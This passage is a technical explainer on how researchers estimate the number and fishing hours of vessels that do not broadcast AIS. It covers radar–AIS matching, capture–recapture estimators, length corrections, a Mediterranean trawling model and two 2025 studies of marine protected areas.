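Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, replaced the straight line with a map of probabilities. They searched a year of global AIS data, about 10 billion positions, for every case that matched a given description, such as a tug travelling at 10 knots that reported its position again ten minutes later. The later positions of all those tugs, plotted together, show where a tug moving at that speed is likely to be after ten minutes. They made 1,296 maps, one for each combination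 of six vessel types, six speeds and 36 time intervals.

Most vessels have one AIS position before the image and another after it, and so two maps, $p_a$ and $p_b$. The basic way to combine them is to multiply them at each location $z$ and rescale:

$$p(z)=\frac{p_a(z)\,p_b(z)}{\int p_a(s)\,p_b(s)\,ds}.$$

Multiplying the maps works when the two positions provide different information. If both are within a minute or so of the image, the maps are almost identical, and multiplying them counts the same evidence twice, which gave true matches far too low a score. For vessels with a position within ten minutes of the image, the researchers instead used a weighted average of the two maps, a rule they chose by comparing the scores with expert judgment.

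The value of $p$ at a bright object is the matching score, measured in vessels per square kilometre. The program accepts the pair with the highest score, removes both from the list and repeats. At some point the scores become too low to accept. In principle, an analyst should accept a match if

$$p_v\,p_d>d_d\,p_d+p_f .$$

Here $p_v$ is the matching score, $p_d$ is the chance that the radar detects the vessel, $d_d$ is the density of untracked vessels and $p_f$ is the density of false detections. The left side is how likely this vessel is to have produced a detection at that spot. The right side is the same likelihood for an untracked vessel or a false detection, and roughly equals the number of unmatched detections per square kilometre. A score high enough to support a match in an empty sea may therefore be too low in waters with many untracked vessels.

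The rule is a little circular, since the number of unmatched detections depends on which matches the analyst accepts, but the circularity made little difference in this case. Two analysts who judged the pairs by eye put the cut-off between 0.000005 and 0.0001. The density of unmatched detections in one of the study areas, about 0.000027, was within that range. Few pairs scored in the range, and only nine matches, or 2%, were ambiguous.

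A cut-off that is too strict misclassifies tracked vessels as untracked. It also makes the radar seem to miss more broadcasting vessels than it does, which inflates the later correction. If the cut-off is too loose, an untracked vessel can be paired with a nearby broadcasting vessel that the radar failed to detect. Wei, in *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections*, a guide to Global Fishing Watch's newer satellite data, warns of such false pairs and advises choosing the cut-off to suit the purpose. Wei recommends a score above 0.001 for a public map, where matches have to look right, and a score below 0.00001 for finding vessels that are definitely not broadcasting. Anything in between counts as a potential match.

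Paolo and colleagues used a single match-score cut-off for the whole world. The score multiplies the map value by the probability that the radar would detect the vessel and by a factor for how well the vessel's known length agrees with the length in the image. They summed the detection probabilities of all broadcasting vessels near the images, which gave 17 million expected detections, and chose the cut-off that produced 17 million matches. This balances the two kinds of error overall, but one kind could still dominate in a particular region.

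### A simple estimate from two lists

Kroodsma and colleagues tested their method on longliners, which catch tuna with baited hooks on long lines. They bought 24 images from RADARSAT-2, a Canadian satellite, with pixels about 40 metres wide. Fifteen showed the Indian Ocean north of Madagascar between October 2019 and January 2020, and nine showed the Pacific between French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands in August and September 2019.

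Before counting, the researchers had to remove 911 AIS devices that were not on vessels. Longline crews attach AIS beacons to their gear to find it again, and in these waters the beacons outnumbered the vessels several times over. The beacons are far too small to appear in the radar images, so leaving them in would have made the radar seem to miss many more vessels than it did.

That left 203 broadcasting vessels, which appeared 529 times in total because more than half were in several images. All counts below are of appearances, even where the paper calls them vessels.

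| | Detected by radar | Missed by radar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting AIS | 391 | 138 | 529 |
| Not broadcasting | 102 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 493 | unknown | unknown |

The simplest way to fill in the unknown cells is the dual-system estimate, which ecologists call the Lincoln–Petersen estimate and use to count animals. Let $n_1$ be the number on the AIS list, $n_2$ the number on the radar list, $m$ the number on both, and $N$ the unknown total. The radar detected $m/n_1$ of the broadcasting vessels. If it detects other vessels equally well, it must also have detected that share of the total, so $m/n_1=n_2/N$ and

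$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{529\times493}{391}\approx667 .$$

Subtracting the 529 broadcasting vessels leaves about 138 untracked ones. The same figure comes from dividing the 102 unmatched detections by the radar's detection rate of 74%. (That the radar also missed 138 broadcasting vessels is a coincidence.)

Matching errors noticeably affect the estimate of untracked vessels. Kroodsma and colleagues counted between 99 and 109 unmatched detections, depending on how they resolved the doubtful pairs. Their estimate ranges from 133 to 150 vessels because each rejected match adds an unmatched detection and lowers the detection rate.

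Sampling error looks small by comparison. The usual large-sample formula for the standard deviation of $\hat N$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_2(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{m^3}}\approx 8,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 652 to 682 for the total. The real interval should be wider, since one vessel that is hard to see can account for several of the misses.

### Correcting for length

The dual-system estimate assumes that the radar detects untracked vessels as often as tracked ones. There is strong reason to doubt this, because 97% of the broadcasting vessels that the radar missed were shorter than 60 metres, and small vessels are also less likely to broadcast.

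Kroodsma and colleagues measured how detection depends on vessel length by using broadcasting vessels that were almost certainly inside a radar image. The radar detected about 20% of 20-metre vessels and more than 90% of 60-metre vessels, and the rate rose roughly linearly between those lengths. For longer vessels it stayed at about 91%. An unmatched 20-metre vessel should therefore count as five vessels, and a 60-metre one as 1.1. This is Horvitz and Thompson's weighting method, with the radar's detection rate in place of the chance of carrying a tracker.

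The difficulty is that analysts know the length of an unmatched vessel only from the radar image, and those lengths are unreliable. A 45-metre vessel that looks 20 metres long would count as five vessels when it should count as fewer than two. The researchers therefore worked backwards. They started with a possible set of true lengths, predicted what the radar would have recorded, and adjusted the set until the prediction resembled the actual record. In their notation,

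$$\ell_E=L(\alpha\odot\ell_A),$$

where $\ell_A$ is the number of untracked vessels of each true length, in steps of one metre, and $\alpha$ is the detection rate at each length. Multiplying the two, length by length, gives the vessels that the radar should detect. The matrix $L$ then spreads each true length over the lengths that the radar might report for it, using the errors observed for broadcasting vessels. The result, $\ell_E$, is the expected radar record. The chosen $\ell_A$ is the one for which $\ell_E$ comes closest to the 102 unmatched detections in both number and spread of lengths.

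The estimates are 172 ± 30 untracked vessels in the Indian Ocean and 19 ± 3 in the Pacific, with 90% confidence intervals. They total about 191, or 27% of all vessels, compared with 138, or 21%, from the simple method.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the Indian Ocean. The radar found 14 unmatched vessels in the Pacific, and dividing by the average detection rate of 74% already gives 19. The same division gives 119 for the 88 unmatched vessels in the Indian Ocean, far below the estimate of 172, which implies that the radar detected only about half of the untracked vessels there. Those vessels were smaller, with a median length between 30 and 35 metres, compared with 40 to 45 metres in the Pacific.

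Kroodsma and colleagues estimated how many of the untracked vessels were fishing vessels by assuming the same proportion as among broadcasting vessels under 60 metres. On that assumption, 32–40% of the fishing vessels in the Indian Ocean area and 10–12% of those in the Pacific area were untracked. These figures cannot be generalised to the world's longliners, because the researchers chose the two areas for their heavy fishing.

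The researchers also tested the correction on vessels whose number they knew. They estimated detection rates and length errors from a random part of the broadcasting fleet, then used only the radar detections of the rest to predict how many vessels there had been. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average error was 9%. This is good evidence that the calculation works, and the confidence intervals come from the same test. But every vessel in the test was broadcasting, so it could not show whether untracked vessels are harder to detect. If they are more often made of wood or fibreglass, which reflect radar poorly, the true number would be higher than 191. The researchers acknowledge that they did not allow for this.

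The register of the Indian Ocean's tuna commission offers some independent support for the radar estimate of 32–40%. The researchers found no AIS record for 39% of the registered vessels from the Seychelles and 38% of those from Taiwan, the two fleets that did about 90% of the tracked fishing in the area. Some registered vessels may not have been in the area at the time, so the agreement may be partly luck.

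### When both sources miss the same vessels

The dual-system estimate requires both lists to cover the same population of vessels at the same moment, which is easy when one of them comes from a single image. It also requires correct matches and no false detections. Independence is harder to satisfy, because whether a vessel broadcasts must be unrelated to how easily the radar detects it.

The direction of the error is predictable. Let vessel $i$ have probability $p_i$ of broadcasting and $q_i$ of being visible to the radar, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. On average, $n_1=N\bar p$, $n_2=N\bar q$ and $m=N(\bar p\,\bar q+\operatorname{Cov}(p,q))$, so in a large population

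$$\hat N\approx N\,\frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\bar p\,\bar q+\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)} .$$

If vessels that broadcast are also easier for radar to detect, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. Vessel length alone produces this pattern, so 667 is best treated as a minimum. The estimate could instead be too high if, for example, large steel vessels kept their AIS off while small fibreglass boats had to broadcast. Captains who switch off AIS for a particular trip can also violate the independence assumption.

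Correcting for length helps because vessels of the same length are more alike in how visible they are. They can still differ in hull material and in ways that nobody recorded.

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower bound for populations in which some members are harder to detect than others. In its two-list form, each vessel has its own probability $p_i$ of appearing on a list, and that probability is the same for both lists. Let $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the numbers of vessels that appear on neither list, on one and on both. Their expected values are $\sum(1-p_i)^2$, $2\sum p_i(1-p_i)$ and $\sum p_i^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

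$$\Bigl(\sum p_i(1-p_i)\Bigr)^2\le\sum p_i^2\,\sum(1-p_i)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f_0\ge\frac{f_1^2}{4f_2}.$$

In the longline data, 240 vessels appeared on exactly one list and 391 on both. The bound is $240^2/(4\times391)\approx37$ vessels on neither list. Adding the 631 observed vessels gives a total of at least 668, which is practically the same as the dual-system estimate and well below the length-corrected total of 720.

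The assumption that a vessel is as likely to appear on one list as on the other is hard to defend here, since AIS and radar miss vessels for different reasons. The bound is better suited to repeated passes by the same satellite, if analysts can recognise a vessel from one pass to the next, which is difficult without a name. It also sets no upper limit on the number of vessels, because a thousand 8-metre wooden boats without AIS could have been fishing in the same waters without changing any of the counts.

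### The global map

Paolo and colleagues applied much the same matching method to coastal waters worldwide. They processed 753,030 radar images taken between October 2016 and February 2022, and based their results on 23.1 million vessel detections from 2017 to 2021.

Satellites pass over some waters much more often than others, so adding up detections would exaggerate the traffic in the places they image most. The researchers divided the detections in each small square of sea by the number of passes. For instance, ten detections in 50 passes give an average of 0.2 vessels. They then added these averages to estimate that about 63,300 vessels were present at any moment.

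The detection rate was estimated from vessels that had broadcast their positions within two minutes of an image. The radar detected more than 95% of those over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply for vessels under 25 metres. It was also lower for vessels less than a kilometre apart, because a neighbouring ship makes the surrounding water look brighter.

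The researchers measured false detections in waters far from shore where almost no AIS-equipped vessels go, off countries where most vessels broadcast and reception is good. If everything the radar detected there was false, they calculate, about 2% of all detections would be false. They give the density in those waters as 5.4 detections per 10,000 square kilometres, which is hard to reconcile with 2%. The 63,300 vessels average only about 12 per 10,000 square kilometres of the area studied, so 5.4 false detections in a single pass would be close to half. The 5.4 may count detections over many passes. Even at 2%, false detections would make up a larger share of the untracked vessels than of all detections, because they rarely match a broadcasting vessel. About 1,270 of the 63,300 vessels would be false, and if none of these matched, they would make up 4% of the roughly 30,000 untracked ones.

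Unlike the longline study, the global map does not correct for vessels the radar missed. Its main result, that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, is a share of only the vessels the radar detected.

### What the range of 72–76% leaves out

An unmatched bright spot could be a trawler, a small tanker or a yacht. Paolo and colleagues trained a neural network to classify these spots, using AIS-equipped vessels of known type. Its inputs are the vessel's length and 11 maps of the surrounding waters, which show features such as depth, temperature, distance from port and the presence of other ships. It correctly classified about 90% of test vessels.

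Turning the network's scores into probabilities requires an assumption about what share of vessels are fishing vessels. Evidence that makes a vessel 50% likely to be a fishing vessel when the assumed share is half makes it 67% likely when the share is two-thirds and 33% likely when it is one-third. Nobody knows the true share for untracked vessels, so the researchers used two extremes, one-third and two-thirds. They estimated that 63% of untracked vessels were fishing vessels under the first assumption and 77% under the second.

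The published range follows almost entirely from these two figures. With about 30,000 untracked vessels, they correspond to 23,100 and 18,900 untracked fishing vessels. The paper's other totals imply roughly 7,300 tracked ones. Then

$$\frac{18{,}900}{18{,}900+7{,}300}\approx72\%,\qquad \frac{23{,}100}{23{,}100+7{,}300}\approx76\% .$$

The number of untracked fishing vessels differs by more than a fifth between the two cases, but their share of all fishing vessels differs by only four percentage points. The share changes less because untracked vessels make up most of the total, so a change in their number changes both the numerator and the denominator. The number of untracked vessels is therefore less certain than the narrow range of the share suggests.

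The range also omits errors in matching and detection, which could easily be larger. At its midpoint, 21,000 fishing vessels, or 74%, are untracked. If the radar detects 80% of tracked fishing vessels but only 60% of untracked ones, the true share is 79%. If a tenth of the vessels counted as untracked are really tracked vessels that the program failed to match, the true share is 67%. Both cases are hypothetical but seem plausible.

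The classifier was trained on vessels that broadcast, so using it on vessels that don't is another case of transportability. Paolo and colleagues expect it to mistake some fishing vessels for other types in places such as Southeast Asia, where very few vessels are tracked, and to mistake pleasure boats for fishing vessels near wealthy cities and in the fjords of Norway and Iceland.

They say the map undercounts vessels. Many industrial fishing vessels are between 10 and 20 metres long, a range in which detection falls off quickly, so the true number is probably substantially higher. They suggest that a length correction like the one for longliners could estimate the missing vessels, but they did not attempt it. The estimate of fishing in Asian waters is probably too low as well, because some busy grounds extend beyond the satellite coverage. Small vessels are the least likely to carry AIS,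 so including them should raise the untracked share.

The map leaves out most of the high seas, where the share of untracked vessels is lower. Paolo and colleagues cite earlier work that found 60–90% of fishing vessels using AIS far from shore, which fits the results for longliners. Local shares vary even more. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) derives from the same data that 87% of fishing vessels in the bay were untracked, compared with 9% of all other vessels. Few of the vessels there fish, so the share for all vessels is only 16%. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) reports from the same data that 21% of all vessels in the Baltic were untracked.

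### Counts published in 2025 and 2026

The closest update covers protected waters. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) compared satellite detections with public tracking for 2022 to 2024 and found that 67% of the fishing vessels detected in these areas were untracked. The share was 80% in the areas with the strictest rules. In unprotected waters, it was about the same as the overall 67%, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, an article by the research team.

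Two-thirds is lower than the 72–76% for 2017 to 2021, but the drop may not mean that more fishing vessels have started broadcasting, because AIS reception and the matching methods both improved around 2022. The number of radar images also fell from about 400 a day to about 250 after one of the two Sentinel-1 satellites stopped working in December 2021, according to Global Fishing Watch's *SAR object detections* (2022).

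An area can also have a high untracked share but very few vessels. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in protected areas that ban industrial fishing, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. If four out of five of those vessels are untracked, there is still only one untracked vessel per 25,000 square kilometres. With so few vessels, a handful of false detections could also change the share substantially.

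*Dark fleet emissions model*, a working document from the research group emLab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates ship emissions, including those of vessels that don't broadcast. emLab collaborates with Global Fishing Watch. The document reports that 62% of the fishing vessels detected by radar matched an AIS signal. If that figure is right, 38% were untracked, about half the 72–76% that Paolo and colleagues found in their global map.

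Some of the gap may be real. The data run to 2024, AIS use has grown, and Global Fishing Watch and emLab's *Quantifying Ocean-based Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) describes cleaner detections and an improved matching method. It reports that the new dataset contains more than 32 million detections from over 932,000 images, and its list of changes shows three revisions to the matching method in 2025.

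But the 62% comes from adding up all detections, apparently without dividing by the number of passes. Satellites take images of European waters more often than of most others, and fishing vessels there are more likely to broadcast. The data behind the global map suggest that adjusting for passes makes a large difference. Paolo and colleagues matched about 17 million of some 23 million detections, or roughly three-quarters, but after they adjusted for passes, only about half of the vessels present were tracked. The two totals may not cover exactly the same images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

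The document's figures are also inconsistent. It lists the matched share for ten classes of fishing vessel, from 21.5% for the shortest to 70.4% for the longest. emLab defined the classes so that each should contain a tenth of the unmatched detections, and combining them on that basis gives an overall matched share of about 44%. Until someone publishes a reviewed figure that adjusts for passes, 62% is a weak reason to abandon the estimate of roughly three-quarters, though it shows how much the answer depends on processing choices.

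Optical images have increased the number of detections more than any change to the radar method. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* reports about three times as many vessels in images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites as in the global radar map. These images have a resolution of 10 metres and show some boats under 10 metres long, as well as wooden and fibreglass boats that radar tends to miss. They also cover 30% more of the ocean and, according to Global Fishing Watch's (2025) dataset description, extend to the shore.

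The new count includes many small boats and coastal waters that the old one left out, so the higher total does not mean that the fleet has tripled. The optical count can also miss boats, because the satellites need daylight and clear skies and, as Wei notes, always pass at around 10:30 in the morning, local time. A fleet that fishes at night and lands its catch at dawn could be almost absent from the images. Wei also cautions that the inferred lengths of boats under 30 metres are probably too high and that the separation of fishing vessels from others is preliminary.

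In March 2026, Global Fishing Watch (2026) reported a total of 45 million vessel detections and said that it now maps 100% of the global industrial fishing fleet. Its announcement does not include a detection rate to support that claim or a new estimate of the share of vessels that are untracked.

Global Fishing Watch is now also buying sharper images from the satellite company Planet to look for smaller boats. Its *Partnering with Planet to bring coastal waters and small vessels into focus* estimates that vessels under 12 metres do almost all of their fishing within 20 kilometres of shore, an area that makes up less than 5% of the ocean. Analysts will still need a detection rate for these boats, meaning the share of them that the images pick up. They usually measure this rate using broadcasting boats of the same size, but few boats this small broadcast, so they may have to use harbour counts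 or boats that agree to carry a position logger.

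## Predicting how many hours untracked vessels fish

A radar count gives $N_0$, but estimating fishing hours also requires $\bar Y_0$, the average activity of the untracked vessels. A vessel looks the same in a radar image whether it is towing a net, steaming home or waiting for better weather. An AIS track would show which it was doing, but a radar image does not include one.

### From presence to hours

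Averaged over many passes, detections do carry information about time. Suppose the radar detects $D$ fishing vessels in a patch of sea on an average pass, and the passes are a fair sample of the 8,760 hours in a year. The hours of fishing there in a year are then

$$H=8{,}760\times D\times\frac{s\,\varphi}{q}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of the supposed fishing vessels that really are fishing vessels, $q$ is the radar's detection rate, and $\varphi$ is the share of their time in the patch that the vessels spend fishing. If the radar detects an average of half a vessel per pass, 90% of the detections are real fishing vessels, the detection rate is 80%, and the vessels fish for 60% of the time, the patch has about 2,960 hours of fishing a year.

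Nobody observes $\varphi$ for untracked vessels, and $s$ and $q$ are uncertain too. But where nearly every vessel broadcasts, an analyst can get $H$ from AIS and $D$ from radar, then calculate the hours per detection, $H/D$, without knowing $\varphi$, $s$ or $q$. This ratio converts radar detections into fishing hours. Applying it to waters that have only radar data requires the ratio to be transportable, since $\varphi$, $s$ and $q$ may all differ there.

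The timing of the passes can also matter. If the satellites always pass at the same hours, and one fleet is usually towing then while another is heading to port, the same number of detections represents different amounts of fishing for the two fleets.

### Learning the conversion in the Mediterranean

Marsaglia, Parisi and colleagues (2024) estimated the conversion for trawlers in *Shedding light on trawl fishing activity in the Mediterranean Sea*. The Mediterranean suits this purpose because European Union rules require AIS on larger fishing vessels, which provides examples to learn from in the north. Few North African vessels broadcast, so the predictions are needed in the south.

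The researchers used Global Fishing Watch data for 2017 to 2021 and divided the sea into cells of 0.2 degrees, about 22 kilometres on a side. For each cell, they totalled the fishing hours in the AIS data and, separately, the radar detections of fishing vessels per satellite pass. They left out the three nautical miles nearest the coast, where port traffic and pleasure boats distort both kinds of data. They counted AIS hours only for vessels that the radar had detected at least once, so that both sources described roughly the same fleet. About 90% of the fishing vessels that appeared in both sources were trawlers, so the estimates mainly describe trawling.

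A cell full of untracked vessels has many detections but few AIS hours, so a model fitted to such cells would predict far too few hours per detection. Marsaglia and colleagues therefore trained the model only on cells that had some AIS data and where the number of unmatched detections was less than 90% of the number of matched ones. They chose this limit by checking how many cells qualified and where they were. Almost all the qualifying cells were in the northern Mediterranean.

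The model predicts a cell's fishing hours from four things:

- the number of radar detections in the cell;
- an index of detections in the surrounding cells;
- the depth of the water at the centre of the cell;
- the distance from there to the coast.

The index is useful because fishing spills over from one cell into the next. A trawler towing at 3 knots crosses a 22-kilometre cell in about four hours, so it may well fish in cells where no satellite happens to catch it. The index for cell $i$ is

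$$G^*_i=\frac{\sum_j v_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j x_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the number of detections in cell $j$ and $v_{ij}$ is a weight for how closely the two cells are connected in space and time. A cell scores high if the cells around it were busy over the 60 months of data.

A generalized additive model links these predictors to fishing hours. Ordinary regression gives each predictor a straight line, so that every extra detection adds the same amount. An additive model fits a smooth curve to each predictor instead and adds the curves together:

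$$\sqrt{E[Y]}=\beta_0+f_1(\text{detections})+f_2(G^*)+f_3(\text{depth})+f_4(\text{distance}).$$

Here $Y$ is the fishing hours in a cell, and each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, with a limit on how much it can bend. Because of the square root, the same change in one predictor adds more hours in a busy cell than in a quiet one. If the right side rises from 20 to 30, predicted hours rise by 500, from 400 to 900. If it rises from 60 to 70, they rise by 1,300.

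The fitted curves look reasonable. Predicted hours rise with the number of detections but level off in the busiest cells. Predicted hours are highest in shallow water close to the coast.

### How well the model fits

Marsaglia and colleagues tried all 15 combinations of the four predictors and compared them by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the training data into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted each part once. The model with all four predictors had the smallest average squared error.

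The best model's error was only 6% lower than that of a model that used detections alone. A model that used only depth had an error 79% higher than the best model's. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from the detections, and the estimates depend mainly on how many hours the model assigns to each detection.

The final model has an adjusted R² of 0.58, so it accounts for 58% of the variation in AIS fishing hours among the cells used to build it. (The paper also reports that the model explains 75% of the variance, which probably refers to deviance, a different measure of fit.) Estimates for single cells therefore contain a good deal of error. If the errors in different cells are unrelated, overestimates offset underestimates, and totals for larger areas can be much more accurate. But an error that affects every cell off one country would remain in that country's total.

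Even in the north, some errors seem to affect whole areas. The model predicts fewer hours than AIS recorded in the northern Adriatic, off northern Spain and south of Sicily, where AIS coverage is good, and more than it recorded in the Aegean.

The choice of training cells may explain some of this. A cell with 100 matched detections and 89 unmatched ones passes the test, even though 47% of its detections have no AIS track. The model appears to use all the detections in a cell as a predictor, but the hours come only from vessels that broadcast, so the hours per detection in such a cell would be little more than half the true figure. If many training cells were like this, the model would predict too few hours in the south and wherever every vessel broadcasts.

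### What the model predicts for North Africa

Marsaglia and colleagues then applied the model to the whole sea. They found large trawling grounds along the North African coast, especially off Egypt, Tunisia and Morocco. In most of the poorly tracked areas, the model's estimate exceeded the AIS figure by a median of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 hours per cell per year. A difference of 4,000 hours is equivalent to one vessel fishing 11 hours a day in each cell, every day of the year. The difference was only 100 to 200 hours off Libya, where Italian trawlers have long fished.

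The waters around Tunisia account for 19% of all predicted trawling in the Mediterranean, the same share as the whole Adriatic, which earlier research had ranked as the most heavily trawled sea in the world. Egypt accounts for another 7%. Algeria, Egypt, and Tunisia's Gulf of Hammamet and Gulf of Gabes, the four areas with almost no AIS data, together account for about 30% of the predicted activity.

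That 30% may be slightly off, because the paper identifies areas by number and here gives Algeria the number it uses elsewhere for northern Spain. If the sum included northern Spain by mistake, one of the four areas would be well tracked. Northern Spain accounts for between 3% and 6% of predicted activity, so the error would be a few percentage points at most.

### The check against the fleet register

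Marsaglia and colleagues checked the predictions against the fleet register of the General Fisheries Commission for the Mediterranean, the regional body that manages these fisheries. The register lists 8,369 vessels longer than 15 metres. They compared each area's share of registered vessels with its share of predicted fishing hours, and they describe the two rankings as remarkably consistent.

The register is a useful check because it doesn't depend on satellites. But it lists vessels without their fishing hours, so it mostly tests whether the radar found vessels where they should be. If the model gave every southern vessel too many hours, the areas could still rank in much the same order.

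The places where the vessel register and the predictions disagree may be more informative than those where they agree. Egypt, Algeria and Libya have a much larger share of the registered vessels than of the predicted activity, while the reverse is true of the northern Adriatic, the Aegean and the Gulf of Gabes. Marsaglia and colleagues suggest that this could be because some countries restrict fishing days, larger vessels make longer trips, vessels fish outside their home area, or the register includes inactive vessels. The predicted activity comes mainly from detections, so a registered vessel in Egypt must produce fewer detections on average than one in the northern Adriatic. It may go to sea less often or be harder for radar to detect. Either would mean that the Egyptian fleet differs from the fleets the model was trained on.

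### If southern vessels fish less per detection

The central assumption is that a detection represents the same amount of fishing off Egypt or Tunisia as in a northern cell with the same depth, distance from shore and surrounding traffic. The training data can't be used to test this, because all ten parts of the cross-validation came from almost entirely northern cells. The cross-validation therefore measures how well the model predicts one part of the north from another. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether it is a fair test even for that purpose.

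Suppose the model predicts 100,000 hours off Egypt, but the vessels there fish 30% fewer hours per detection than northern ones. The true figure is then 70,000 hours, and the estimate is 43% too high ($1/0.7\approx1.43$). Marsaglia and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±16% for Egypt, or 84,000 to 116,000 hours, which doesn't include the true figure. Any shortfall of more than 16% in hours per detection would put the true figure below the range.

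The interval is narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in the fitted curves, not the possibility that those curves don't apply off Egypt. The stated uncertainties range from 5% to 20% in every part of the Mediterranean and are only 5–6% in the busiest areas, including both Tunisian gulfs.

The error could also go the other way. In the formula for $H$, each of the three components can differ between north and south:

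- Southern vessels may return to port every night and spend more of their time travelling, which lowers $\varphi$.
- More of the supposed fishing vessels may be something else, which lowers $s$. The classifier learned from vessels that broadcast, and few southern ones do.
- Southern vessels may be smaller, which lowers $q$. Each detection then represents more vessels, so the hours per detection go up.

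If the detection rate were 60% in the south and 80% in the north, the hours per detection would be a third higher in the south. Combined with 30% less fishing time, the estimate would be only 7% too high. The two differences could offset each other in this way, but the published data don't show whether they did.

The main finding holds under fairly large errors of this kind. If vessels in the four areas with almost no AIS data fished 30% fewer hours per detection than predicted, their share of Mediterranean trawling would fall from 30% to 23%. With 30% more hours, it would rise to 36%. For the share to drop below 10%, they would have to fish only about a quarter as many hours per detection as predicted. The comparison between Tunisia and the Adriatic is more sensitive to these errors. With 30% fewer hours off Tunisia, its waters would have 70% as much trawling as the Adriatic, rather than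 an equal amount.

### The researchers' own caveats, and their case for the method

Marsaglia and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals leave out errors in the AIS and radar classifications. Those classifications come from other models, and their errors are hard to quantify. They also say that the results need validation, preferably with local experts. The model may overpredict near the coast, where other traffic is heavy. It predicts some trawling in water deeper than 1,000 metres, which could be vessels in transit or a result of averaging the depth over a large cell on a steep slope. Marsaglia and colleagues did not try to estimate changes from month to month, or to measure effort by the size or number of nets.

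They argue that the estimates are still worth having because the data managers use now are incomplete. Studies of hake, red mullet and deep-water shrimp off Tunisia have included fishing data only from European Union countries, although vessels from both shores of the Mediterranean catch the same stocks. For the waters off Egypt, the public AIS map shows almost no trawling, so an estimate that is 43% too high is still much closer to the truth.

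The argument is convincing for a scientist asking whether Tunisian trawling matters to a shared stock, but weaker for a regulator dividing a fishing quota between countries, because Tunisia's effort would be calculated using a northern rate. Davis and Russo (2024) published the predictions for each cell in *SAR_based_Fishing_Activity_Mediterranean_Sea_Total_2017_2021*, so a North African government with private tracking data could check that rate for its own fleet.

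### Two studies of protected areas

Two studies of industrial fishing in marine protected areas, published in *Science* in July 2025, seemed to contradict each other. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) reported industrial fishing vessels in 47% of coastal protected areas. Raynor and colleagues found little or no industrial fishing in most of the areas that ban it. Both teams combined AIS with the same kind of Sentinel-1 detections, so different sensors can't explain the discrepancy.

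One explanation is that the two teams studied different places. Seguin's team covered 6,021 areas in all the management categories of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), according to Beckwith's summary for the publisher of *Science*, *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*. Many of these areas allow industrial fishing. The IUCN categories describe an area's purpose, so they are only a rough guide to what its rules forbid. Raynor's team chose areas by their actual regulations and the date each ban took effect. The difference in scope is large. Governments report that they protect more than 8% of the ocean, but bans on industrial fishing cover only about 3%, according to Raynor's GIJN article *Using AI and Satellites to Track Illegal Fishing in Marine Protected Areas*.

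| | Seguin and colleagues | Raynor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Protected areas | 6,021, in all categories | 1,380 that ban industrial fishing, 455 of them in the main radar analysis |
| Years | 2022–2024 | 2017–2021 |
| Main measures | share of areas with any detection; fishing hours per square kilometre | vessels per square kilometre during a satellite pass; AIS fishing hours |
| Main result | vessels in 47% of areas | one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres |

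The measures differ at least as much as the places. The 47% counts an area if a satellite ever detected a fishing vessel in it. Raynor's radar results look much worse on that measure, and comparing the shares alone would misleadingly suggest that fishing bans attract fishing vessels. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that 25% of the 455 most frequently imaged areas had no detections, so 75% had at least one. Among all 638 areas with any radar images, 58% had at least one detection.

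In fact, a share of this kind depends heavily on the size of the areas and the number of images. If vessels are spread at random with density $\lambda$, the chance of at least one detection in an area of size $A$ over $n$ passes is

$$1-e^{-\lambda An}.$$

A satellite pass every six days for three years gives about 180 passes. At Raynor's density of one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, an area of 10 square kilometres then has a 9% chance of at least one detection, and an area of 1,000 square kilometres is practically certain to have one. Seguin and colleagues report that size and remoteness predicted fishing better than the management category did. At least part of the effect of size on the presence of vessels may arise because a larger area is more likely to contain a vessel during a pass.

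The bans look effective when judged by density, which is the fairer measure. Vessel density in the strictly protected areas was about a ninth of that in unprotected waters. Only seven of the strictly protected areas had vessels present on more than half of the days with images.

Another of Raynor's results should be read with more caution. According to Scoop's *New Research* (2025), which reprints a press release, 78.5% of the 1,380 areas had no commercial fishing activity, and most of the others averaged less than 24 hours of fishing a year. Chagos, South Georgia and the Great Barrier Reef had some of the highest totals, at about 900 hours a year each, equivalent to one vessel fishing around the clock for five or six weeks. These hours almost certainly come from AIS, since radar does not measure hours and fewer than half of the areas had radar images. But UC Santa Barbara reports that AIS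 missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected in these areas, and Beckwith reports that radar found vessels in 163 areas where AIS showed none. The 78.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that nobody fished in those areas, and the case for compliance depends on the low density of radar detections.

### What still divides the two teams

The teams agree that industrial vessels were less common in the few protected areas that prohibit all extraction, but they disagree, mainly about why. In the University of Montpellier article, Seguin and a co-author argue that governments often place protected areas where few vessels fished in the first place, because this makes international targets easier to meet.

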